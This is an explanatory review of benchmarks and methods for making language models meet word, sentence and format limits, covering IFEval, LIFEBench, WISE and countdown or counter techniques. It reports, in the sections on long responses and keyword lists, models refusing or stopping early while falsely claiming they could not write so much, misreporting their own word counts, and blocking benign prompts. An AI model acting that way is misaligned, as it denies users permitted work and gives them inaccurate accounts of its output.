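Zhou and colleagues published IFEval in 2023, and it became a standard test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. It has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords, capital letters and bullet points. To build each prompt, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request. They then used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand.

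GPT-4 complied with every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, which doesn't count failures caused by opening remarks, closing remarks or bold type. These harmless extras therefore caused only about a tenth of its failures under strict scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% under strict scoring.

A high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model can hit an exact word count. IFEval's word and sentence limits are all "at least", "around" or "at most", while the number of bullet points has to match exactly. In one sample prompt, the task is to say who built the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer has 11 words, so it passes without any control of length.

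Scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum. LLM Stats' *IFEval* page ranks Qwen3.5-27B first of 64 models, at 95.0%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of instruction rather than a general skill. They wrote 58 new constraints, some based on what users had tried, and attached them to 300 user requests that had never been public. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the text. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on this benchmark, IFBench.

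One version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, followed some types of instructions far more often than others. On IFEval, it followed 94.2% of the instructions in the group that includes requests for an exact number of bullet points, but 68.6% of those on length. On IFBench, it followed 45.3% of the counting constraints, 13.3% of those about sentences and 7.0% of those about words.

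The best IFBench scores have since risen above 80%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Pyatkin and colleagues also released similar constraints for training, so part of the rise may come from training on them. The ranking may leave out some of the newest models, since LabIndex describes IFBench as a former component of Artificial Analysis' main index. IFBench spreads 58 constraints over 300 prompts, so each appears too few times to show how reliably a model meets it.

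### Word limits from 16 to 8,192

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of length limits. It tested 26 models on 10,800 prompts, made by combining 360 tasks with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). The tasks were answering questions, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. Half of them were in Chinese, with lengths measured in characters.

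The score depends on the relative deviation D = (L − c) / c, where L is the length of the response and c is the target. For "equal to", it is

100 × e^(5D) if the response is too short, and

100 × e^(−2D) if it is too long or exact.

If a request asks for 100 words, a 90-word response is 10% short (D = −0.1) and scores 100 × e^(−0.5), or about 61. A 110-word response scores 100 × e^(−0.2), or about 82. Zhang and colleagues penalise missing words more because users can delete extra text more easily than they can supply missing text. For "at most" and "at least" requests, any response that meets the limit scores 100.

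On "equal to", 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. A single response scores 60 if it is about 10% too short or 26% too long. The exceptions were o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). On "at most", 19 models scored above 90, but only six did on "at least".

Scores on "equal to" fell steeply at the longest targets:

| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
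|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Missing by the same number of words lowers the score less at long targets, because the formula uses relative deviation. A response that is one word short scores 73 when the target is 16 words and 99.5 when it is 1,024. The low scores on the right of the table therefore mean that responses were hundreds or thousands of words off.

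GPT-4o's results show why "at most" looked easy. With a limit of 8,192 words, it scored a perfect 100 on "at most" and 1.9 on "at least". When it had to write at least 8,192 words, it fell short by 83% on average, writing about 1,400. A model that always stops at that length will stay under any higher limit, whether or not the limit affects its output.

### Why the long responses fell short

Output caps explain few of these failures. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked models for at least 32,768 words, or roughly the provider's maximum if that was lower. Even in the longest tenth of each model's responses, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped far below their providers' advertised maximums.

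Some models refused the task or stopped early, sometimes falsely stating that they could not write so much. This became much more common when the requested length exceeded 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words it affected more than 10% of responses on average. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, so some of this behaviour comes from the original training text rather than from developers' later training. If GPT-4o refused or stopped early at about the average rate, this would explain only a small part of its shortfall. A tendency to write responses of a certain length would explain more.

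Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to end each text with its word count. In their examples, models wrote too much for short limits and too little for long ones, and in both cases the counts they reported were wrong in the direction of the limit. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, reported the requested number even when its text had a different length.

The researchers regard this poor awareness of length as a core reason for the failures. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because Dong and colleagues' probes showed that a model's activations can contain better information about length than the model's own estimate does. The experiment gives firmer support to the practical lesson that a model's stated word count is no evidence of the actual count.

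Reasoning had mixed effects. In its reasoning text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted, counted the words and revised, which helped somewhat with short limits but not with long ones. Among the benchmark's six pairs of related models with and without reasoning, four of the reasoning versions scored 0.2 to 5.9 points higher on "equal to". The other two, from Google and DeepSeek, scored 4.4 and 6.6 points lower.

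o3-mini averaged 96.7 with a 16-word target. A response one word over the target loses 11.8 points, and every other miss loses more, so o3-mini must have written exactly 16 words in at least 72% of its responses. A reasoning model could therefore meet an exact short word count in early 2025. GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning, averaged 57 on the same prompts.

Scores also varied by task, with summaries scoring lowest for 19 of the 26 models. The texts to be summarized were 10,000 to 15,000 words long. To test whether the long input was responsible, Zhang and colleagues had the models continue texts cut to different lengths. Scores fell markedly with longer input for 21 models. Nearly all models also did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese.

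### Length limits in newer models

LIFEBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable test covers the current ones. Two studies from 2026 measure length, but neither is mainly about it.

*StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, asked five models for thousands of stories of "approximately" a given length, with a median target of 5,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the target in 38.4% of its stories, Gemini 3 Flash in 19.4%, Kimi K2.5 in 15.6%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 12.8% and GPT-5.4 in 9.6%. Some of these misses are arguable, since a reader might accept 4,400 words as approximately 5,000, but a model that aimed for the target and could judge length moderately well should come within 10% more often than this.

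Most of the older models met upper limits easily, but some of the newest ones often exceed them. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. Software cut off anything beyond the limit before grading. GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit in all 50 of its briefs, while Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30. Across the main comparison, only 285 of at least 480 briefs stayed below the limit.

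The task encourages long answers because it has twelve steps and graders check each brief for dozens of points. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, longer briefs tended to score much higher, and the rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. A model trained to be thorough might therefore exceed the limit even if it could estimate its length well. This would be an incentive gap, but the overruns would look the same if the model had lost track of its length.

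GPT-6 Astra's record shows that a current model can stay within a limit of this size on a demanding task, but not that it tracks its length precisely, because a brief hundreds of words under the limit also complies.

### Sentences, paragraphs and lists

Limits on the parts of a text give a more varied picture. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, introduced a benchmark called MOSAIC, based on the kind of writing rules a company might use. They asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos, with 1 to 20 rules in each of 4,000 prompts. These are the compliance rates of four of the models for rules that set a number or a structure:

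| Rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At most 25 words per sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two or three paragraphs in the body | 85% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Short paragraphs, ideally 2 to 4 sentences | 82% | 64% | 88% | 62% |
| Reading-ease score of 70 to 80 | 60% | 54% | 81% | 68% |
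| Body in lists that use only dashes | 66% | 42% | 99% | 34% |

The reading-ease score combines average sentence length with the average number of syllables per word. A model has to control both at once over the whole text, which may be why no model did well on this score.

The near-perfect figures for sentence length depend on generous scoring. For such rules, the checking program scores each response from 0 to 1, and Purpura and colleagues count 0.5 or more as compliance. If the score is the share of sentences within the limit, a text with half of its sentences too long would pass. The rule also allows up to 25 words per sentence, which is longer than most sentences in a marketing email.

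All of these models can start a line with a dash, so the low figures for lists can't reflect a lack of ability. DeepSeek-R1 8B followed the list rule only 7% of the time. Other rules probably made it harder to follow, since prompts contained 10.5 rules on average and some are hard to combine. For instance, a body made up entirely of lists can hardly also have two or three paragraphs. When Qwen3 followed the JSON rule, it was more likely to leave out a required marker at the start of the text.

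The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. Compliance dropped in nearly every model when the list had more than 15 rules.

Models find it harder to produce the required number of items as that number grows. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested models on writing stories with a required length and number of sections. Most models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens or 50 sections and fell short beyond that. The exception was LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, a small model trained for long texts, which stayed accurate up to 100,000 tokens. But it scored only 26.1 in LIFEBench for exactly 8,192 words, so good results on one length test don't guarantee good results on another.

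Character limits have received less attention, although page titles, advertisements and text messages often have them. Neither IFEval nor MOSAIC limits the number of characters in a response. The Chinese half of LIFEBench does, but a Chinese character carries about as much meaning as a short word, so those results are weak evidence of how well assistants keep an English sentence under 150 letters and spaces.

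### Thousands of instructions at once

Tests with simpler instructions show that the newest models can keep track of many instructions, although the drop beyond 15 rules in MOSAIC might suggest otherwise. Distyl AI's *IFScale*, published in 2025, tested 20 models on writing a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and models were more likely to follow the earlier instructions.

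Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reran the test on newer models. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the topic, but it has published its code and data. It first repeated the original test on three older models, and its results were within 3 percentage points of the original ones for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. The older models began to drop words somewhere above 100 and missed up to half of a list of 500.

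The newer models did so well on lists of 500 words that Arize had to draw longer lists from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000.

Models also failed for reasons other than losing track of the required words. Claude's safety filter blocked prompts that contained alarming combinations of words, even after Arize had removed the obviously dangerous ones. On lists of more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole token allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that a coherent report could not contain so many required terms.

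The results for the newer models come from only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores also measure the share of words included, not the share of complete reports, so a report that scores 99% on 5,000 words still lacks about 50 of them and would fail a strict check.

Including a word also differs from meeting a word limit. The model can use "revenue" in any sentence, and once it does, it has met the requirement regardless of what follows. Every word changes the total length, so meeting a length limit depends on the whole response. This may be why GPT-5.5 could follow thousands of keyword instructions, while the eleven models in Zhan and colleagues' main comparison, including GPT-5.5, together met very short word limits only about half the time, even with the plainest wording.

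### How much tolerance changes the result

A checker that allowed one word either way would have passed at least 79% of those answers, instead of half. The average error was 0.71 words. Half of the answers missed by at least one word, and the first word of each miss accounts for 0.5 of that average. Each answer that missed by two or more words adds at least one further word of error, so the remaining 0.21 allows for at most 21% of answers missing by that much.

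A percentage tolerance allows larger misses at longer lengths. Ten per cent of five words is half a word, so it would allow no miss on a five-word limit. At 5,000 words it allows 500 words in either direction, and the *StoryScope* models still missed most of the time. Short and long misses probably have different causes too, since a sentence one word too long may only need a better ending, while a story more than 500 words off went wrong well before its last sentence.

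## How the wording of the same limit changes compliance

Eleven models met very short word limits about half the time when the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words". When Zhan and colleagues worded the same limits differently, compliance fell as low as 18.7%. The models could therefore often produce a length under one wording that they missed under another, though no wording raised their average much above half.

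### Twelve ways to set one limit

Zhan and colleagues' test, WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation), has 100 short requests with target lengths of 5 to 12 words. Only the instruction about length changed between versions of a request. Every model answered each request three times per wording, and the same program counted the words. The researchers tested thirteen models but left the two Gemini models out of the main results.

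The table shows how often answers had exactly the right length under each wording, and the difference from the plain wording in the same round of tests. The figures for the two wordings marked with an asterisk cover nine models, which got the length exactly right 54.9% of the time with the plain wording.

| Wording | Exact | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | – |
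| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words.* | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% | −12.2 |
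| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N.* | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% | −30.5 |

Negation alone can't explain these differences. The double negative "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain wording, while a positive sentence that ends with the number reduced compliance almost as much as "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

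Zhan and colleagues attribute the losses to a mixture of negation, sentence length, grammar and how late the number appears. Lateness is a doubtful cause, because the two positive sentences marked with an asterisk are almost equally long and the number comes only two words later in one than in the other. A bigger difference is that one contains "exactly N words" and the other ends with a bare number.

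The whole table follows this pattern. Wordings that contain "exactly N words" lost at most 6.7 points. Those with "N words" but no "exactly" lost 8.6 to 15.2, and those that end with the number lost 18.2 to 30.5. "Exactly N words" is probably far more common in training data than "no word count except N". But this pattern was identified after the results were in, and WISE was not designed to test it. A fair test would put the familiar phrase into the wordings that lost the most points, as in "Use no length except exactly N words".

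Individual models also differ from the average. Claude Opus 4.8's compliance fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the sentence ended with the number, but was 83.0% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The same wording lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 49.3% to 5.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with "Never use more or fewer than N words" (67.0%) than with the plain wording (58.3%).

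### Different wordings, different mistakes

The wording also affected whether answers were too long or too short. With "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", 52.1% of answers were too short and 13.9% too long, as if the models gave more weight to "exceeding". With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", errors in both directions were common, and the average error was 2.96 words, compared with 0.71 for the plain wording.

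Extremely short answers were most common with the wording "Use no word count except N", where 9.3% of answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5% for the plain wording. Asked for gold's chemical symbol in five words, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." under the plain wording and just "Au" under the other.

"Au" is also a natural answer to the question when there is no limit. Unfamiliar wordings may give the number less influence, so that the model gives its usual answer, which is too short for some questions and too long for others. WISE has no answers written without a limit, so it can't confirm this.

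People had little trouble understanding the instructions. The plain wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" were the only ones that all five annotators read as exact. Even for "Use no word count except N", which lowered the models' scores by 30.5 points, 18 of the annotators' 20 judgments were that it required exactly N words. The annotators did not judge the double negative or the two longer positive sentences.

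### Changes in the ranking of models

A benchmark's ranking of models can also depend on how it words the limit. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain wording but fifth under "Use no word count except N". Under that second wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the 54 pairs of models without a tie, 13 changed order.

Some of these changes would happen even with the same wording. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording twice, and in their figures for individual models, 5 of 55 pairs of models changed order between the two runs. Only 4 of 54 changed order under "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", so that wording had no clear effect on the ranking. The 13 reversals are harder to attribute to chance, especially since Opus fell to 24.0% while Sonnet scored 41.7%.

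### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other requirements, using a positive wording, a direct prohibition and an "avoid" wording for each. These are the results for six models:

| Requirement | Positive | Prohibition | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
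| Return only JSON with the given fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The keyword results suggest that some models misread "avoid" as applying to the keyword itself instead of to using it the wrong number of times. With Gemini 2.5 Flash included, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under the "avoid" wording. GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%.

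Here the negative instruction had too much effect. The usual problem with prohibitions is that they have too little, and the model uses a word that the prompt forbids. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that in 27% of such failures, the prohibition made the forbidden word more likely.

The effect was smaller for the range of 8 to 12 words, where a response can miss the midpoint by a word or two and still comply.

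JSON scores were low because the checker rejected any text around the data, including the Markdown markers for a code block. They therefore don't conflict with MOSAIC's near-perfect JSON scores. The average improvement under the "avoid" wording came entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, apparently because it left out the markers more often. DeepSeek Chat got worse, and both Claude models scored zero under every wording. These results are weak evidence that "avoid" helps with JSON in general.

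### Ordinary variations in a prompt

Few users would type "Use no word count except 5", so WISE probably overstates how much wording matters in everyday use. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested more ordinary variations in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine related prompts for each of the 541 in IFEval. Three rephrase the original, three add another requirement, and three change a detail such as the number of words or the setting of the task.

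GPT-5 complied with 95.9% of the original prompts, but with all ten prompts in only 78.4% of the groups. This drop alone doesn't show that wording matters, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. Its actual score was higher because its failures clustered in certain groups.

Llama 3.3 70B complied with 92.1% of the original prompts. When it answered each prompt ten times, with some randomness, all ten answers complied for 85.6% of the prompts. When it instead answered ten related versions of each prompt, all ten answers complied in only 71.0% of cases, so randomness alone doesn't explain the drop.

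Rephrasing accounted for little of this. Llama complied with the original prompt and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of groups, compared with 80.0% for the original and the three prompts that added a requirement. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.4% and 86.5%. IFEval's word limits are also much looser than those in WISE, so a response's length can change more without breaking them.

Word limits were among the less reliable instructions. Across six models, average compliance with word limits fell from 89.7% for single prompts to 63.3% for whole groups, while compliance with the required number of bullet points fell only from 94.8% to 88.1%. On word limits, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%.

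Dong and colleagues also took 48 prompts for Qwen3-8B and changed only the word limit in each, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Raising a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, although any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. Any small change to a prompt can lead the model to write a different text, and some of those texts will be too long, so the failures may not mean that it had particular trouble with 610. Adding a general request to follow instructions carefully did not improve results.

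### Edits that make GPT-5 write less

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* examined which changes to a prompt make a model write a short answer. The starting prompts were questions such as "How to cook an omelette?", with no length limit. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited each prompt up to four times in a row, adding, removing or replacing one idea each time. It was told that the aim was to enforce a word limit, but not that success meant an answer of fewer than 50 words.

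With unguided edits, GPT-5 wrote a short enough answer 32.67% of the time. When the edits followed rules derived from earlier successes and failures, the rate rose to 86.02%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 29.92% to 49.24%.

Since the original prompts had no limit, these gains mostly show that adding a suitable one works better than other edits. They don't show that rewording the same limit would help GPT-5 as much. The rules for GPT-5 are to use a low explicit number or ask for a single paragraph, and to avoid vague words such as "brief" and lengths set for the question instead of the answer. Another rule is to avoid asking for 100 or 200 words, but this reflects the scoring, since an answer of exactly 200 words would count as a failure in this study.

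Some of the advice depends on the model. The rules list character limits as ineffective for GPT-5 but effective for GPT-5 mini. A language model wrote these rules by summarizing many edits, so they are weaker evidence on wording than WISE's direct comparisons.

### What a success under another wording proves

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, because the model often succeeds when the request is slightly reworded. In WISE's first round of tests, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 met 54.7% of the limits under the plain wording and 4.7% under "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Each wording had 300 answers, so chance can't explain the gap. About half of Haiku's failures under the second wording must therefore have a cause other than an inability to write an answer of that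 length.

A single success is much weaker evidence. "Jupiter is the largest planet" is a natural sentence that happens to have five words, so a model could write it without any control over length. The argument also covers only the failures that a better wording removes. Even with the plain wording, the eleven models missed about half of the limits, and changes in wording don't explain those misses.

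The argument also doesn't show that the remaining fault comes from incentives. An unfamiliar wording could make it harder for the network to find the number and use it while writing, which would be a capability gap. Training could also have taught the model to treat some phrases as strict and others as loose. Or the model may have learned to count only in response to a familiar phrase, in which case its ability to count would depend partly on the wording.

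Some evidence from inside models suggests that wording affects how a model processes an instruction. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations for a prompt that predicted whether the response would comply. This direction was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. However, they studied only four small, older models.

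Better wording doesn't always help. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed coding rules almost perfectly when the rules matched how the models usually write code, but did worse when the rules conflicted with those habits, however the prompt presented them. A strong habit of writing long answers could similarly outweigh any wording of a word limit.

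WISE's word targets go no higher than 12, so its results don't show how much wording matters when a request is for 1,000 words, where losing track of length may cause larger errors. WISE also caps each answer at 120 tokens. The cap hardly affects the compliance figures, because an answer that reached it would already have far too many words, but it limits how large the measured errors could be and leaves little room for reasoning.

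The lack of reasoning may matter more. Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5, and *Don't Say It!* (2026) found that this can make a model much worse at following a negative instruction. When asked to describe a word without using certain other words, gpt-oss-20b complied 92.3% of the time with reasoning and 72.2% without. A model that reasons could also restate "Use no word count except 5" as "exactly five words" and check a draft against it, so the gaps between wordings may be much smaller with reasoning on.

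## What counters, retries and tools fix without retraining

Without retraining, models meet exact word limits far more often when they have an aid for keeping count. When researchers asked GPT-4.1 for exact lengths of up to 1,000 words, it met 2% of the targets after a plain request and 94% when it wrote a countdown alongside its text. Its parameters were the same both times, so whatever its training rewarded did not prevent it from complying. But most of these aids also make the limit harder to overlook, and some make the text worse.

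### Countdown markers

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, by Juncheng Xie and Hung-yi Lee, adds a set of rules to the request. For each number from the target down to 1, the model writes the number in angle brackets, followed by one word. It then writes a zero and stops, and software removes the markers. A five-word answer under these rules would look like this:

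`<5>Paris <4>is <3>France's <2>capital <1>city. <0>`

The markers replace an internal count and also help with planning, because they show how many words remain for the ending.

Xie and Lee tested this on free text, with any topic and targets of 1 to 1,000 words, and on 175 set tasks from the MT-Bench-LI benchmark. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers to the set tasks.

| Model | Free text exact, plain | Free text exact, markers | Set tasks exact, plain | Set tasks exact, markers | Quality, plain | Quality, markers |
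|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 9.7% | 74.9% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 8.6% | 73.7% | 5.73 | 5.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 7.4% | 63.4% | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% | 32.0% | 4.61 | 4.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 2.3% | 40.6% | 3.65 | 3.98 |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 46.9% | 80.6% | 4.63 | 4.69 |

The paper's abstract says GPT-4.1 scored above 95% on the set tasks, but the results table gives 74.9%. Most models did worse on these tasks than on free text, probably because they had to answer a particular question while following the countdown.

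The countdown can fail badly. In a test with 50-word summaries, markers raised Qwen3-8B's exact hits from 5% to 91%, but also raised its average error from 7 words to 111. Since only 9% of the summaries missed the target, those must have missed by an average of about 1,200 words. o4-mini sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect this happened because the countdown resembles a request to reveal the model's hidden reasoning.

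The paper attributes the gains to models' inability to count reliably without help. As evidence, it reports a test in which eleven models were asked how many "tokens" were in sentences of one to ten words. Average accuracy fell below 20% at ten words, but answers were scored against the number of words, so a model that correctly reported the number of its own tokens would often have been marked wrong.

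The gains are better evidence of a missing count, but they could have another cause. The prompt repeats the target, gives detailed rules and shows an example, and the markers serve as a reminder of the limit at every word. These reminders and instructions might also help a model that had given the limit too little weight. A control could keep the same rules but put a star before each word instead of a number. If the stars helped nearly as much, the count would not be the main reason for the improvement.

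### A counter outside the model

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had software do the counting. The software pauses the model after each sentence, counts the text so far and inserts a short note with the total. The model then continues with the note in its context. If the target is 100 words and the total so far is 83, a final 17-word sentence would reach it.

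The researchers tested three small open models on summaries of US government reports, biographies, and answers to general questions from a dataset called ELI5. Targets ranged from 100 to 400 words or from 5 to 30 sentences. Word counts had to be within 10 of the target, and sentence counts had to be exact.

| Task and model | Words, plain | Words, counter | Sentences, plain | Sentences, counter | Quality with word limits, plain → counter |
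|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 47.5% | 35.6% | 79.5% | 4.95 → 4.93 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 43.2% | 46.6% | 80.1% | 4.81 → 4.72 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 73.7% | 26.4% | 97.9% | 3.12 → 3.14 |
| Biographies, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2% | 45.2% | 24.5% | 80.2% | 3.22 → 3.32 |
| Questions, Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 91.2% | 8.06 → 7.50 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 44.5% | 33.5% | 95.8% | 7.45 → 7.33 |

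DeepSeek V3 scored the quality of the answers, and its scores are comparable only within a task. They barely changed for summaries and biographies but fell for some of the general questions. The largest drop was from 7.83 to 6.78, when Qwen3-8B answered these questions under a token limit. Xiao and colleagues observed that models sometimes wrote up to the target length even when this made the answer worse.

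With the counter, the model meets sentence limits more often than word limits. It gets an updated count after every sentence, so it can meet a sentence limit by stopping at the right number, but to meet a word limit it also has to make the last sentence the right length. Many of the remaining word errors could therefore be planning failures, although updating the count only once per sentence may also be too infrequent.

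Xiao and colleagues also tried giving the models a worked example instead of a counter. An example also draws attention to length, but it lowered success on word limits for all three models in summaries and helped only modestly in biographies. Extra attention to the limit is therefore unlikely to explain most of the counter's benefit. A better test would be to give the models false counts. If the software reported 80 words for every 100 written, a model that relied on it should overshoot the target by about 25%.

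Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, tried to measure how much each part of the task contributes to the error. They had models number the words in a text, count in larger steps, divide a target length among the sections of an answer, and write while keeping their own count. Counting errors were the largest and planning errors the smallest. But the planning measure only checked whether the section lengths added up to the target, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can end a sentence at a given word.

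They also found that very frequent counting disrupted the writing and made models stop early. Their method, MarkerGen, therefore has the model plan and draft the text first, then rewrite it while software inserts word counts at shrinking intervals. For a 200-word target, the first counts appear after 100, 150 and 175 words. Across four benchmarks and five models, this reduced the average error from about 17% of the target to about 5.5%, without lowering quality scores overall. Xiao and colleagues got much worse quality from MarkerGen when they rebuilt it, and blame the counts inserted mid-sentence.

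Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, steered length without inserting anything into the text. They trained a second network to predict, at each token, the value

−(1 − γ^r),

where r is the number of tokens still to come and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The value is close to 0 near the end of a response and close to −1 when much remains. Using these predictions to guide the choice of tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact lengths from 30.9 to 64.8 on a version of LIFEBench that counts tokens.

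Making the limit more prominent can't explain this improvement, because the model gets no reminders. But the second network influences which tokens the model writes, so the result doesn't show that Qwen would use a count if it had one. Preparing for the end still helps, since on school mathematics problems with about 200 tokens per solution, steering kept about 63% of the answers correct, compared with 6% for cutting the text off.

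### Counting by running code

A model that can run code can get an exact count whenever it needs one. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let four models write Python, run it and revise their answers over up to ten rounds. One of the tests, Collie, requires text that follows exact rules, such as a paragraph of four sentences that end with given words.

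DeepSeek V3 satisfied 33.3% of Collie's requests without code, 54.9% with code, and 77.9% with code and two worked examples. With examples but no code it scored 33.8%, so the examples helped only when combined with code. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, examples alone raised the score from 37.9% to 49.7%, about half of the gain from using both, which raised it to 62.1%.

Access to code does not always help. On IFBench, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's score fell from 34.8% to 30.6% when it could run code but had no examples. A model has to write the right check, run it and then fix the text. Even a correct program may define a word differently than the user does. Collie and IFBench mix many kinds of rules, so these figures don't show how often code would help a model meet a word limit.

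There is only indirect evidence on whether assistants check length this way without being told to. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) gave small open models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. In one of the two areas, Qwen3-4B needed a tool but did not call it in 14.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 30.1% and Llama 3.2 3B in 39.0%. A model may be even less likely to call a tool for a word limit, because a text of roughly the right length doesn't look wrong. Larger assistants with more training in tool use may do better.

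### Retries and their costs

Retrying is the simplest aid. A program checks the answer and asks for another if the length is wrong. Xie and Lee compared this with countdown markers for GPT-4.1 on the set tasks, allowing up to 15 rounds:

| Method | Exact length | Average rounds of retries | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| Countdown markers | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then a version with markers | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
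| Retries without earlier attempts in view | 32.0% | 11.6 | 4.23 |
| Retries with earlier attempts in view | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |

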